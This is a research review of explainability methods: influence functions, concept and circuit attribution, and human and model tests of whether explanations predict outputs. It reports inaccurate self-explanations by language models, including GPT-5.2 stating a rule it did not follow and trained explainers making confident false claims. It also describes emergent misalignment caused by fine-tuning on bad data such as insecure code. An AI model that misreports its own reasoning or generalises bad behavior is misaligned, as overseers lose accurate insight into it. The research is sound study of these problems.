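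### Finding bad data and detecting memorisation

Influence scores are most useful when the question is about the data. Yeh and colleagues took photographs of cars and horses, mislabeled 40% of them, and trained a classifier that reached only 55% accuracy. They then simulated a person checking labels in order of the size of each example's coefficient. This uncovered as many wrong labels as checking by influence function, and retraining on the corrected labels gave the most accurate classifier of the methods compared. The method works because the coefficient's formula includes ℓᵢ′, which is large when the network's output for an example is far from its label. A list of outliers that repeats from one output to the next is a poor explanation of any single output, but it is useful to someone cleaning a dataset.

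Such lists can also explain a particular mistake. In another test by Yeh and colleagues, a network misclassified an antelope as a deer. The training examples that counted most against "antelope" included photographs of antelopes next to other animals, labelled as the other animal. The remedy is to fix those labels, which doesn't require knowing how the network recognises antelopes.

Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to trace 1,592 answers that had been marked wrong back to the model's training data. For 28.5% of them, it found a passage that supported the model's answer, and many of those answers were acceptable alternatives. For instance, the model had called Ricky Gervais an actor, and he is both an actor and a comedian.

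Influence scores can also help show whether a model has memorised its answers. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). For each model, they ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. If the models solved the mathematical problems by recalling memorised answers, documents containing those answers should rank highly.

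The top 500 documents contained the answer for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. Missing answers don't explain these low figures, because a search of part of the collection found worked steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents that ranked below the top 500.

The documents that did rank highly often showed how to solve the problem. Twenty of the questions asked for the slope of a line through two points. Code or mathematics for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of these questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even when the numbers differed. This mostly didn't happen with control questions that had similar wording but needed no reasoning.

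Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models use a general strategy based on "procedural knowledge" in the documents. The evidence against simple lookup is fairly strong but has gaps. The 5 million documents are a small sample of the training data, so more influential ones may be missing. The calculation also covered only the networks' feed-forward layers and ignored the attention layers, where some kinds of reasoning may take place. It left out the later fine-tuning as well.

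The influence scores don't establish that the models calculate slopes as the documents do, by dividing (y₂ − y₁) by (x₂ − x₁). The models do write out steps of this kind in their answers, but a document containing the formula may have taught a model to write those steps without determining how the network does each subtraction and division. The scores help rule out one broad kind of procedure, which is more than importance scores usually do, but they leave many others possible.

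### Influence on concepts and circuits

The query in an influence calculation can be any quantity that changes smoothly with the weights, whether an output or the activity of a component inside the network. Three methods from 2026 use this, and they might seem to supply the missing account of the model's procedure.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, start from the complaint that a list of top examples doesn't show what about each example made it important. Their method needs a concept vector v, a direction in the numbers of one layer that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". Researchers find this vector beforehand. If a(q) is the layer's list of numbers for a query q, then v · a(q) measures how strongly the concept is active. Concept Influence puts the gradient of this quantity where the ordinary formula has the gradient of the query's loss:

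score(z, q) = ∇[v · a(q)]ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. They mixed equal numbers of bad and harmless examples, ranked them, and retrained the model without the highest-ranked ones. On all four datasets, removing examples by Concept Influence reduced the bad behavior more than removing them by ordinary influence scores.

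Concept Influence's lists also made more sense. In response to a query about revenge, the fine-tuned model gave a violent answer that mentioned identity checks and privacy law in passing. The ordinary scores pointed to data about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence pointed to data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

The concept vector is useful even without an influence calculation. The "vector filter" scores a training example by v · a(z), the concept's activity on that example, without using gradients or estimating what training on it would do. It took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 for Concept Influence. On a real collection of conversations, it gave the best results of all the methods. A model trained on the 5% of conversations with the safest scores followed instructions as well as one trained on everything, and its "evil" score,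 on a scale from 0 to 100, was 0.8 instead of 2.3. The filter sometimes failed completely when the bad data looked nothing like the trait, as with mistakes in school mathematics, and the gradient methods were more reliable in those cases. The influence calculation therefore adds information about the effect of training, but we know from the vector that the model represents anything like "evil", and even the vector doesn't show how the model uses that representation.

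*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) estimates the influence of training examples on parts of a network whose function researchers have already described. Its main example is the induction head, a component of an attention layer that continues repeated sequences. If a text has mentioned "Ada Brook" and the word "Ada" comes up again, an induction head raises the probability of "Brook". Before calculating any influence, the method needs a measure for finding such heads, the set of weights that belong to the head, and a probe that scores how well the head does its job. It then estimates how each training example affects the probe's score through those weights alone.

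Chen and colleagues checked the scores by retraining four language models with 14 to 160 million weights. Leaving out the most influential examples, at most 10% of the data, delayed or weakened the induction heads. Repeating those examples made the heads form sooner, but doing the same with random examples did not. The influential texts were repetitive and included XML files, LaTeX documents, database records and strings of meaningless repeated characters. Examples chosen for one induction head also affected the others. But the heads eventually became about as strong with or without the top examples, and they kept developing even without a random 95% of the data during the critical period. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads come from the training data as a whole, and that the influential examples mainly change how fast the heads form.

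This explains how a component develops. The method took the algorithmic part, a description of what the component does, as an input. Someone who saw only the list of XML files and repeated characters might guess that the head has something to do with repetition, but would not learn that it finds an earlier copy of the current word and raises the probability of the word that followed.

The scores did help with one question about the head's role. Researchers had long suspected that induction heads help models learn from examples within a prompt. When Chen and colleagues strengthened or weakened the heads by changing the training data, the models' ability to use earlier text rose or fell too. The result supports the suspicion, although repetitive data could have improved the heads and this ability separately, and Chen and colleagues allow for hidden causes of this sort. They also acknowledge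 that the scores leave out a training example's indirect effects on a head through changes to the components that feed into it.

Most behaviours have no well-described component to start from. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) therefore first build a description of one behaviour, a language model's refusal of harmful requests. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts one layer's numbers into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They choose 75 features that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests, and fit a weighted sum of them to the log probability that the model begins its reply with "I can't". They then estimate how one training step on each training example would change the weights in that sum.

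The result can explain refusal only as well as the weighted sum does. On harmful requests, the sum was 67.3% accurate at predicting whether the model would refuse, compared with 62.6% for always predicting the more common outcome. On a balanced set it was 63.9% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. On a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, it was only 1.6 percentage points more accurate than always predicting the more common outcome. Habibi and colleagues therefore treat the sum as a rough stand-in that shows the direction in which features push, not as the model's full decision rule. It was still useful for choosing training data. Retraining without examples that mainly affected unintended features raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over training on the full set.

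## Can people given these explanations predict the output on a new input?

In most experiments, people with explanations predict no better than people without them, but there are clear exceptions. The AND and OR models showed that one importance map can fit several rules. But readers also have expectations about which rules are likely, so it takes experiments to find out how much maps help in practice.

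### Questions about photographs

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) tested how well 280 crowdworkers could predict a model that answers questions about photographs by choosing from 1,000 possible answers. Each worker received one question, such as "Is it raining?" or "What time is it?", and 100 photographs. Some workers had to predict the model's exact answer for each photograph, and others had to predict only whether its answer would be right. During the first 50 photographs, some workers learned the model's actual result after each guess. The last 50 were the test, and nobody received feedback on them.

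Feedback alone raised workers' accuracy at predicting the model's exact answer from 21.3% to 51.1%. Always guessing the model's most common answer to each question would have scored 31.4%. On the easier task, feedback raised accuracy by about 13 points, from 62.7%.

Explanations made no significant difference on either task. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried an attention map over the photograph and the question, a GradCAM map, and a chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers with the answers themselves hidden. None of these helped workers, whether they had no feedback or had feedback and could also see the explanation for the test photograph.

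Much of what workers learned from feedback was about the model's habits, such as often answering "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the photograph shows, and giving times like "daytime" rather than clock times. An importance map can show that the sky affected an answer, but it doesn't show that the model will answer "no".

The maps did contain some information about the model. A small network that received the question and the GradCAM map predicted with 73% accuracy whether the model would be right, compared with 65% when it received general features of the photograph instead of the map. But this network trained on two-thirds of a large dataset, while the workers had 50 photographs. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

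### Film reviews and incomes

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected over 2,100 predictions. They used their versions of the forward and counterfactual tests, which compare each student's accuracy before and after seeing explanations, and added two safeguards:

- The model was wrong on half the inputs in the forward test, and the edit changed the output half the time in the counterfactual test. Students therefore couldn't do well just by giving the correct label or by assuming that nothing would change.
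- Students had to answer every question, so a method couldn't look good by covering only the easy cases.

One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples and predicted the output on 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs again.

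On the income data, LIME raised students' accuracy by 11.25 points across the two tests, from an average of about 71%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 20 points. On film reviews, LIME added only 0.99 points, with an interval from about −9 to 11. Hase and Bansal also tested Anchor, which finds rules such as "if the review contains 'bittersweet', the output is very likely positive", and a method that lists edits that would change the output. Neither method clearly improved accuracy on either kind of data, and showing students several explanations together didn't either.

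Even LIME's success is a little uncertain. Hase and Bansal reported 20 changes in accuracy, two of which were significant at the 5% level. If no explanation had any effect, about one of the 20 would reach that level by chance.

One of the film-review questions shows how importance scores can mislead. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the output changed to negative. LIME's explanation of the original sentence was a weighted sum that started from a constant of 0.91. It gave five words, including the three that were replaced, weights smaller than 0.04. Anyone who trusted those numbers would have expected the output to stay positive. Only 7 of 13 answers to this question were right after students saw explanations, and no method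 improved on their earlier answers.

The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. LIME had the highest average rating for film reviews, 4.8, although it barely changed the students' accuracy there. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students were more often right when they rated an explanation highly.

### Fake hotel reviews

Perhaps people would learn more if they could try inputs of their own. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) let 173 participants do this with two models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are right only about 60% of the time on this task, so participants had few preconceptions to interfere with their predictions of the models' outputs. The models were a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each word, and BERT, a transformer from 2018.

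Participants guessed the output for a review, then had three minutes to edit it to make the model less confident. They weren't allowed to change what the reviewer said about the stay. For the 20 training reviews, the output and the highlighted words changed as participants typed, but the 10 test reviews had no highlights. Participants made about 7.5 edits per review, so each saw the model's output for about 225 different texts.

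Explanations still didn't improve prediction. For the linear classifier, participants guessed right 54.5% of the time with the word weights and 53.1% without explanations. For BERT, accuracy was 56.4% with LIME, 56.6% with Integrated Gradients and 57.1% without explanations. These results make large benefits unlikely, since the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from −2.1 to 6.7 points for the linear classifier's weights and from −5.5 to 5.4 points for LIME.

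The highlights showed the weights that the linear classifier used, so inaccurate scores can't explain the linear result. But participants saw weights only for the words in 20 reviews. To predict the output on a new review, they would have had to remember those weights and add up dozens of them. Arora and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on property prices, in which people could predict the output of a linear model with two inputs but not one with eight.

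Participants did pay attention to the highlights. Depending on the method, 43% to 67% of their first deletions and substitutions fell on the top fifth of highlighted words.

One kind of explanation helped people edit reviews to change BERT's output, but did not help them predict it. Arora and colleagues trained a linear classifier to imitate BERT, and it gave the same output on 88% of reviews. They showed one group the classifier's word weights and a list of the 20 words most strongly associated with each class. On the test reviews, this group changed BERT's output 31.6% of the time, compared with 12.4% for the control group, 7.7% with LIME and 13.6% with Integrated Gradients. However, the group with the word lists correctly predicted BERT's output only 55.7% of the time, slightly less often than the control group.

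Knowing a few words that push an output one way can be enough to change it, but predicting it requires some idea of how all the words in the review combine. Unlike an importance map, which covers one review, the word lists also describe the model's behaviour across many.

### People and networks as students

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) ran a smaller experiment with 30 crowdworkers. Each worker saw 40 film reviews with highlighted words and a classifier's outputs, then predicted the outputs for 20 more reviews without highlights. The classifier got half of the reviews wrong. The workers' average accuracy was 68% with LIME, 69% with attention weights and 75% with words highlighted at random. With only 30 people in three groups, none of the differences was significant.

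Pruthi and colleagues suspected that people can't learn to predict a text classifier from so few examples, so they mostly used neural networks as the students. These networks learned to imitate the classifier from reviews with highlighted words, then made predictions on reviews without highlights. After training on 2,000 reviews without highlights, one student network matched the classifier on 92.6% of new reviews. Adding highlights from LIME left this figure unchanged, while highlights from Integrated Gradients raised it to 93.6% and those from attention weights raised it to 95.2%. A weaker network improved from 71.1% to 78.1% with attention weights, but it also reached 75.8% with randomly chosen highlights.

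Some highlights therefore carry information that a learner can use if it has thousands of examples and a training procedure designed to exploit them, but people have neither. People would also have to choose between methods that disagree. When LIME and Integrated Gradients each picked the most important 10% of the words in a review, only 16% of their choices overlapped, compared with 10% for random choices.

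### Huskies, leaves and foxes

The clearest success for importance maps comes from Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 crowdworkers for three tasks and analysed the results of about 240 in each, after excluding people who didn't cooperate:

- The first network was meant to tell huskies from wolves, but had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass.
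- The second identified leaves from two plant families that can't be told apart by shape, so that people would have to notice details such as the veins or the edge of the leaf.
- The third distinguished kit foxes from red foxes in photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. Half of the photographs were ones it got wrong.

In each of a task's three sessions, people studied five images with the network's outputs and importance maps, then predicted the outputs for seven new images without maps. They could look back at the earlier images, which reduced the strain on memory that some of Hase and Bansal's students had reported. Each person took part in only one condition, whereas Hase and Bansal's students had all made predictions without explanations first, so practice could have contributed to their later scores.

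In the last session on huskies and wolves, people who had seen GradCAM maps correctly predicted the network's output 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for the control group, which saw no explanations. Accuracy was about 78% for people who had seen Occlusion or SmoothGrad maps. Another group saw maps of visually striking areas, made without using the network, and was right 61.4% of the time. The benefit therefore came from information about the network, not from maps making people study the images more carefully.

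Gains on the leaves were smaller. Accuracy in the last session was 78.6% in the control group, 86.3% with SmoothGrad and 85.3% with Integrated Gradients. The plain gradient was one of the least useful methods for huskies but one of the most useful for leaves over the three sessions. On the foxes, no method had a significant effect. The control group finished at 58.8%, and the groups with maps finished between 54.1% and 62.6%.

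To find out why the results differed between tasks, Colin and colleagues tested whether the fox maps were less accurate. They used a standard check, deleting the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far the output dropped. Accuracy on this check didn't explain the difference. Methods that did well on it were no more useful to people, and possibly slightly less useful.

The visual similarity of the highlighted areas in the two classes was a much better guide. An importance map highlights a region without showing which feature of that region the network responds to. When a map highlights the snow behind a wolf, the viewer has little left to work out. When it highlights a fox's ear, the viewer still doesn't know whether the network responds to a pointed tip or a broad base. This account is plausible, but it rests on three tasks, and maps failed on only one of them.

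### Training examples as explanations

Hase and Bansal also built a network that classifies an input by comparing it with prototypes, which are typical cases learned from the training data. Its explanation shows the most similar prototype and up to six importance scores. On altered inputs, these explanations raised students' accuracy by 9.53 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 18. On fresh inputs, accuracy changed by −2.64 points, with an interval from about −12 to 7. Hase and Bansal suggest the explanations may help only when people can see them alongside the input.

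For example, the network rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and its closest prototype was "*Murders by Numbers* isn't a great movie, but it's a perfectly acceptable widget". Both sentences start with a criticism and then soften it. The altered version kept this structure, and the output stayed positive. Among students who saw prototype or LIME explanations for this question, correct answers rose from three in six to five in six.

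Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *PROTOTEX*, built a similar network to detect propaganda in news sentences. They showed people a sentence and five training sentences representing the prototypes that most affected the network's output. People predicted the output correctly 50% of the time, compared with 43.3% with five random training sentences and 40% for guessing.

Much of that difference comes from people answering that they had no idea, which they did in 8% of responses with the network's examples and 23.3% with random ones. Among the other responses, about 54% were right with the network's examples and 56% with random ones. The network's examples seem to have made people more willing to make a prediction, but no more accurate when they did.

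Both of these networks compare the input with prototypes as part of producing their output. By contrast, researchers calculate a list of influential training examples afterwards, for a network that makes no such comparison.

In *FASTIF*, Guo, Rajani and colleagues (2020) tested influence functions, but with a second network making the predictions instead of people. They trained this network to imitate a model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, then trained it a little further on examples that were influential for a particular test input. This usually brought its prediction for that input closer to the original model's output than training on random examples did.

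The result is less informative than it sounds, because training a near-copy of the model on the examples that most influence an input should change its output on that input almost by design. Guo and colleagues also tested the second network on the same input for which they had calculated the influence scores, not on a new one.

None of these experiments tested whether people given influence scores can predict a model's output on a new input, so that question is still almost entirely open.

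### Predicting language models

The models in these studies are old and tiny by current standards. Hase and Bansal's income classifier had two inner layers of 50 units each, and BERT was among the most advanced models tested.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) studied versions of the language models Llama, Mistral and Qwen, but the predictor was again a model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The experiment used 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini received the first question and a model's answer to it, with or without an explanation of that answer, then predicted the same model's answer to the second question.

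Naming the word that MExGen ranked highest made almost no difference. An example shows why. When asked who patented a high-pressure engine in 1805, the model answered "Arthur Woolf", and the explanation was that the most important word was "Arthur". That doesn't help anyone predict the model's answer to a different question.

Quoting the top-ranked sentence helped much more. The ranking seems to matter, because for the Llama model the top-ranked sentence added 16.9 points and a random one only 4.5. When another language model rewrote the highlighted evidence in more fluent prose, the benefit fell to about 2 points.

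The quoted sentence may have revealed little about the model. In the method as described, GPT-5-mini receives the original input, but the prompts in the appendix leave out the passage, so a quoted sentence could help by supplying facts that the second question asks about. With DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor, the top-ranked sentence added only 3.9 points for the Llama model. In a separate test, a smaller language model was trained on the explanations and then answered new questions with the passage available. Quoting the top-ranked sentence in the explanations changed its agreement with the original models by at most one point.

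The largest gains came from step-by-step reasoning that the models wrote before giving their first answer. It raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 18 to 24 points. To see how much of the gain was specific to each model, the researchers also gave GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and had it predict another model's answers.

| Source of the reasoning | Gain in predicting Llama | Gain in predicting Mistral | Gain in predicting Qwen |
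|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Mistral | 19.0 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
| Qwen | 22.8 | 17.4 | 22.3 |

Each model's own reasoning helped most in predicting its answers, but another model's reasoning provided most of the same benefit. The reasoning must therefore be largely information about the passage and the questions. In one case, it included the fact that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, so any competent model would probably decline to say when the Eastern office was founded. We also don't know how closely GPT-5-mini's use of explanations resembles a person's.

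### Where explanations have helped

The table shows the main results, with changes in percentage points. An asterisk marks changes that the researchers reported as statistically significant. People made the predictions in every row except the last three.

| What the model did | Explanation | Accuracy in the control | Change with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered questions about photographs | Attention map or GradCAM | 51.1% | Not significant |
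| Classified incomes | LIME | 70.7% | +11.3* |
| Classified film-review sentences | LIME | 62.7% | +1.0 |
| Classified whole film reviews | LIME | 75% (random highlights) | −7 |
| Classified whole film reviews | Attention weights | 75% (random highlights) | −6 |
| Detected fake reviews (linear) | Word weights | 53.1% | +1.4 |
| Detected fake reviews (BERT) | LIME | 57.1% | −0.7 |
| Detected fake reviews (BERT) | Integrated Gradients | 57.1% | −0.5 |
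| Told huskies from wolves | GradCAM | 62.9% | +21.2* |
| Identified leaves | SmoothGrad | 78.6% | +7.7* |
| Told kit foxes from red foxes | Six kinds of map | 58.8% | −4.7 to +3.8 |
| Classified incomes and film reviews, altered inputs | Prototypes | 63.1% | +9.5* |
| Classified incomes and film reviews, fresh inputs | Prototypes | 69.7% | −2.6 |
| Detected propaganda | Similar training examples | 43.3% (random examples) | +6.7 |
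| Answered questions about a passage | Top-ranked word | – | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| Answered questions about a passage | Top-ranked sentence | – | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| Answered questions about a passage | Step-by-step reasoning | – | +18.4 to +24.0 |

These explanations often fail to help people predict the output on a new input, but not always. Some of the failures are weak evidence, because an experiment with ten people in each group can easily miss a gain of several points. The hotel-review results are stronger evidence, because they make a benefit close to the one found for huskies very unlikely.

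Importance maps helped people most when knowing which part of the input a model uses was almost enough to work out its rule. A network that separates huskies from wolves by the background is almost certainly responding to snow or grass. We would expect this pattern from Günther and colleagues' proofs, which show that a map can be informative when the user already knows enough to narrow down the possible models. LIME may have succeeded with incomes for a similar reason. A census record has a few columns with familiar meanings, and most people can guess whether more education points to a higher or lower income. It is much harder to guess what a network does with a fox's ear, or how it weighs "bittersweet" against the rest of a sentence.

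## What does the prediction test measure, and what does it miss?

A score on a prediction test depends on the information in the explanation, what the predictor already knew, and how well the predictor can use both. People can therefore fail the test with a complete and correct explanation, or pass it with a useless one.

### Failing with the whole model in view

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with 1,250 people on the prices of New York apartments. About 1,000 of them worked with a model that estimated each price by a weighted sum of the apartment's features. One version used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other added six more. Some people saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only the features and the estimated price. All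 the participants with a model studied its estimates for ten apartments, then guessed what it would estimate for twelve new ones. The two versions gave the same rounded price for ten of the new apartments, so for those ten only the presentation differed.

People who saw two weights made the smallest errors, while those who saw eight made the largest, doing worse than people who saw none. A second experiment with 750 other people and lower prices gave the same result.

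The eight weights fully described the model's procedure and stayed on the screen while people guessed, so neither inaccuracy nor forgetting can explain the failure. People still had to multiply eight numbers by their weights and add up the results. Those without the weights had less to distract them from the ten earlier estimates, which were a reasonable guide. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, partly because people who saw the weights were also worse at correcting the model's inflated price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. That difference nearly disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual.

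In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to run small decision trees, weighted sums and neural networks by hand. To make the arithmetic easier, they provided a form for the sums and networks that listed every multiplication and addition, with blanks for the results. People then had to predict the model's output after a small change to the input, without redoing the calculation. Accuracy fell as the number of operations rose. That number depends on the input as well as the model, and one of their example trees takes 17 operations for one input and 32 for another.

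Slack and colleagues conclude that a model shouldn't count as interpretable if people can't do these tasks. That standard is sensible for a lawyer who has to check a client's risk score. But the people who failed on the largest networks had the entire calculation in front of them and couldn't finish it without a slip. Someone who gets 999 steps in every 1,000 right will complete a 1,000-step calculation correctly 37% of the time, and a 10,000-step calculation less than once in 20,000 attempts.

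A person may also know the procedure but lack a fact that the model uses. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) repeats an example in which a language model decides that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. The altered question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A person who knows that the model compares weights still can't predict its answer without knowing what weight it would assign to a dollar bill.

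### Language models as predictors

The easiest way to pass the prediction test without learning about the model is to do the model's task oneself. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, a person who knows the right answers will predict 90% of its outputs. Hase and Bansal guard against this by having the model be wrong on half of the test inputs, so the same person would score only 50%. Recent work that uses language models in place of people suggests that this safeguard is too weak.

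*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses language models as the predictors because comparing many kinds of explanation on people costs too much. Running 24,560 combinations of settings with GPT-4o-mini cost about $7. In each run, the predictor first receives a description of the task, sometimes with an explanation of the classifier as a whole. It then sees examples with the classifier's outputs, sometimes with an explanation of each one. Finally, it predicts the classifier's outputs on new texts, without explanations.

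The explanations in *ConSim* describe a classifier's internal activity as a set of concepts, each represented by a few words. When the predictor saw the real class names, these explanations made no clear difference. The researchers suspected that the predictor, GPT-4o-mini, was taking a shortcut and ignoring the concepts, so they also ran the test with anonymous labels, replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0", for example. With these labels, the explanations clearly helped. *ConSim* acknowledges that there is no proof that people would rank the explanations in the same order.

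Poché, Jourdan and colleagues investigated the shortcut in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), using classifiers that sort biographies by profession, reviews by opinion, news by topic and short texts by emotion. The classifiers had mislabeled half of the test texts. Four language models, each with 8 billion to about 15 billion weights, made the predictions. The explanations they received were concepts, LIME scores or written justifications.

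In the most revealing condition, the predictor got the task description and the class names but no examples, outputs or explanations. It still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Even if it matched every one of the classifier's correct outputs, which would give 0.5, it must also have matched at least 40% of the errors:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

The predictor had no information about this classifier, so it must have made many of the same mistakes independently. This is plausible when a text would mislead most readers or has the wrong label in the dataset.

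Explanations added little to the predictors' scores. Three of the four predictors improved slightly, and the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, got worse. For a classifier of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method represented the concept for "dentist" with words like "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another gave "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as a concept that counted against the class. The average score was 0.712 with either method. Telling the predictor to simulate the classifier generally lowered its score.

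These results may mean that the explanations contain little information the predictor didn't already have, or that the predictor doesn't use them because solving the task directly is easier. Poché and colleagues favour the second reading but say they haven't shown that the explanations went unused. The gains were clearest for emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where solving the task directly is less reliable.

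Anonymous labels block this shortcut, but an explanation can reveal what the labels stand for. Poché and colleagues showed this with a fake explanation method whose concepts are the names of the classes. With real labels, the method adds nothing, since it explains the output "surgeon" by the concept "surgeon", but with anonymous labels it links Class_0 to "surgeon", and the predictor can go back to solving the task. This method beat every real one, although it contains no information about how the classifier works. Removing the class names from explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a word like "scalpel" would also reveal the label.

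For future tests, Poché and colleagues recommend:

- including extra cases that the classifier gets wrong
- adding a fake method that leaks the labels, so that readers can see how much leaking is worth
- using several predictors, preferably strong ones, and reporting each separately
- repeating the test enough times for stable results, and reporting the size of each effect along with its significance
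- choosing new or difficult tasks that the predictor can't easily solve from what it already knows

Their own predictors were small and didn't reason before answering, so the shortcut may matter less, or more, with stronger ones.

### When models explain themselves

Language models can also explain their own answers in words. Two studies from 2026 used prediction tests to check whether these explanations are informative, and reached opposite conclusions.

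Mayne and colleagues took rows from seven datasets, most of them tables of patients, employees or bank customers, and turned each row into a short description with a yes-or-no question. Eighteen models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, answered the questions and explained their answers. A predictor then saw the question, the model's answer and a second case that differed from the first in at most two features, such as a patient's age. It predicted the model's answer to the second case with and without the explanation. The test used 7,000 such pairs of cases and five predictors.

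Explanations raised average accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues also report the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Qwen3-32B, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 81.4%, a gain that closed 36% of the gap to perfect prediction. Across the models, the share of the gap closed ranged from 11% to 37%.

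Much of the gain didn't depend on which model wrote the explanation. Substituting an explanation from a model in another family that had given the same answer achieved 28% to 33% of the possible improvement, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. The difference was statistically significant in every family, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models' explanations contain information about themselves that outsiders lack. But the difference is only about one percentage point of accuracy, and the rest of the gain could come from any sensible argument for the answer.

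The predictors' errors suggest another source. Without explanations, they often expected the answer to change when it didn't.

| Predictor | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Wrongly expected a change, without | Wrongly expected a change, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 38.8% | 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 35.4% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 29.9% | 14.5% |
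| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 21.0% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 17.2% | 11.8% |

A predictor that always predicted the same answer would never make this mistake, whatever the explanation contained, so making fewer such mistakes is weak evidence that a predictor has learned the model's rule. The two predictors that did best without explanations also gained less than half as much from them as the others did.

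Some explanations were badly wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. For each of the larger models, about 6% to 9% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied odd model behaviour on prompts that mostly came from real users. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing a function randomNum(max, min). It usually claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. A language-model agent investigated by editing the prompt and collecting 30 new responses for each edit. Renaming the parameters to a and b reduced the number of responses with the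 error from 26 in 30 to 1 in 30, so the names "max" and "min" had apparently misled the model.

Each investigation produced claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed it by at most 15. The false claims were hard to dismiss because they came from hypotheses the investigator thought worth testing. Predictors judged the claims after reading the model's full response, with or without the model's explanation of its behaviour.

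Ordinary explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did not improve the predictions of any of five predictors, from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Karvonen and colleagues then trained the two models to explain themselves, using reports from other investigations. The new explanations helped the weakest predictors but harmed the strongest. They contained confident, specific statements about which edits would matter, many of them false, and these misled strong predictors that would have judged well from the response alone.

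Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. A description of a patient has a few named features, so an explanation that names the decisive ones comes close to stating a rule. A long prompt has many more features that might matter, and these investigations deliberately looked for behaviour that was hard to anticipate. Mayne and colleagues' weaker results outside ordinary tables fit this account. On moral dilemmas, explanations achieved on average only 6% of the possible improvement in prediction, and some models' explanations made prediction worse. On questions about social stereotypes, the figures for two models were 3% and 9%.

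The controls also differ. Karvonen and colleagues' predictors always saw the model's full response, which may already contain much of what an explanation would add, while the other study's control saw only a yes or no. Predictor strength explains less of the difference in results, since even Gemma-3-12B gained nothing from the untrained explanations. Neither study used the other's questions, so it isn't clear how much each difference matters.

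Neither study included people, either. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. With GPT-4's explanations of its original answers, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more right answers out of 700. Confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One participant changed a right prediction to a wrong one because the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which seemed to imply that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

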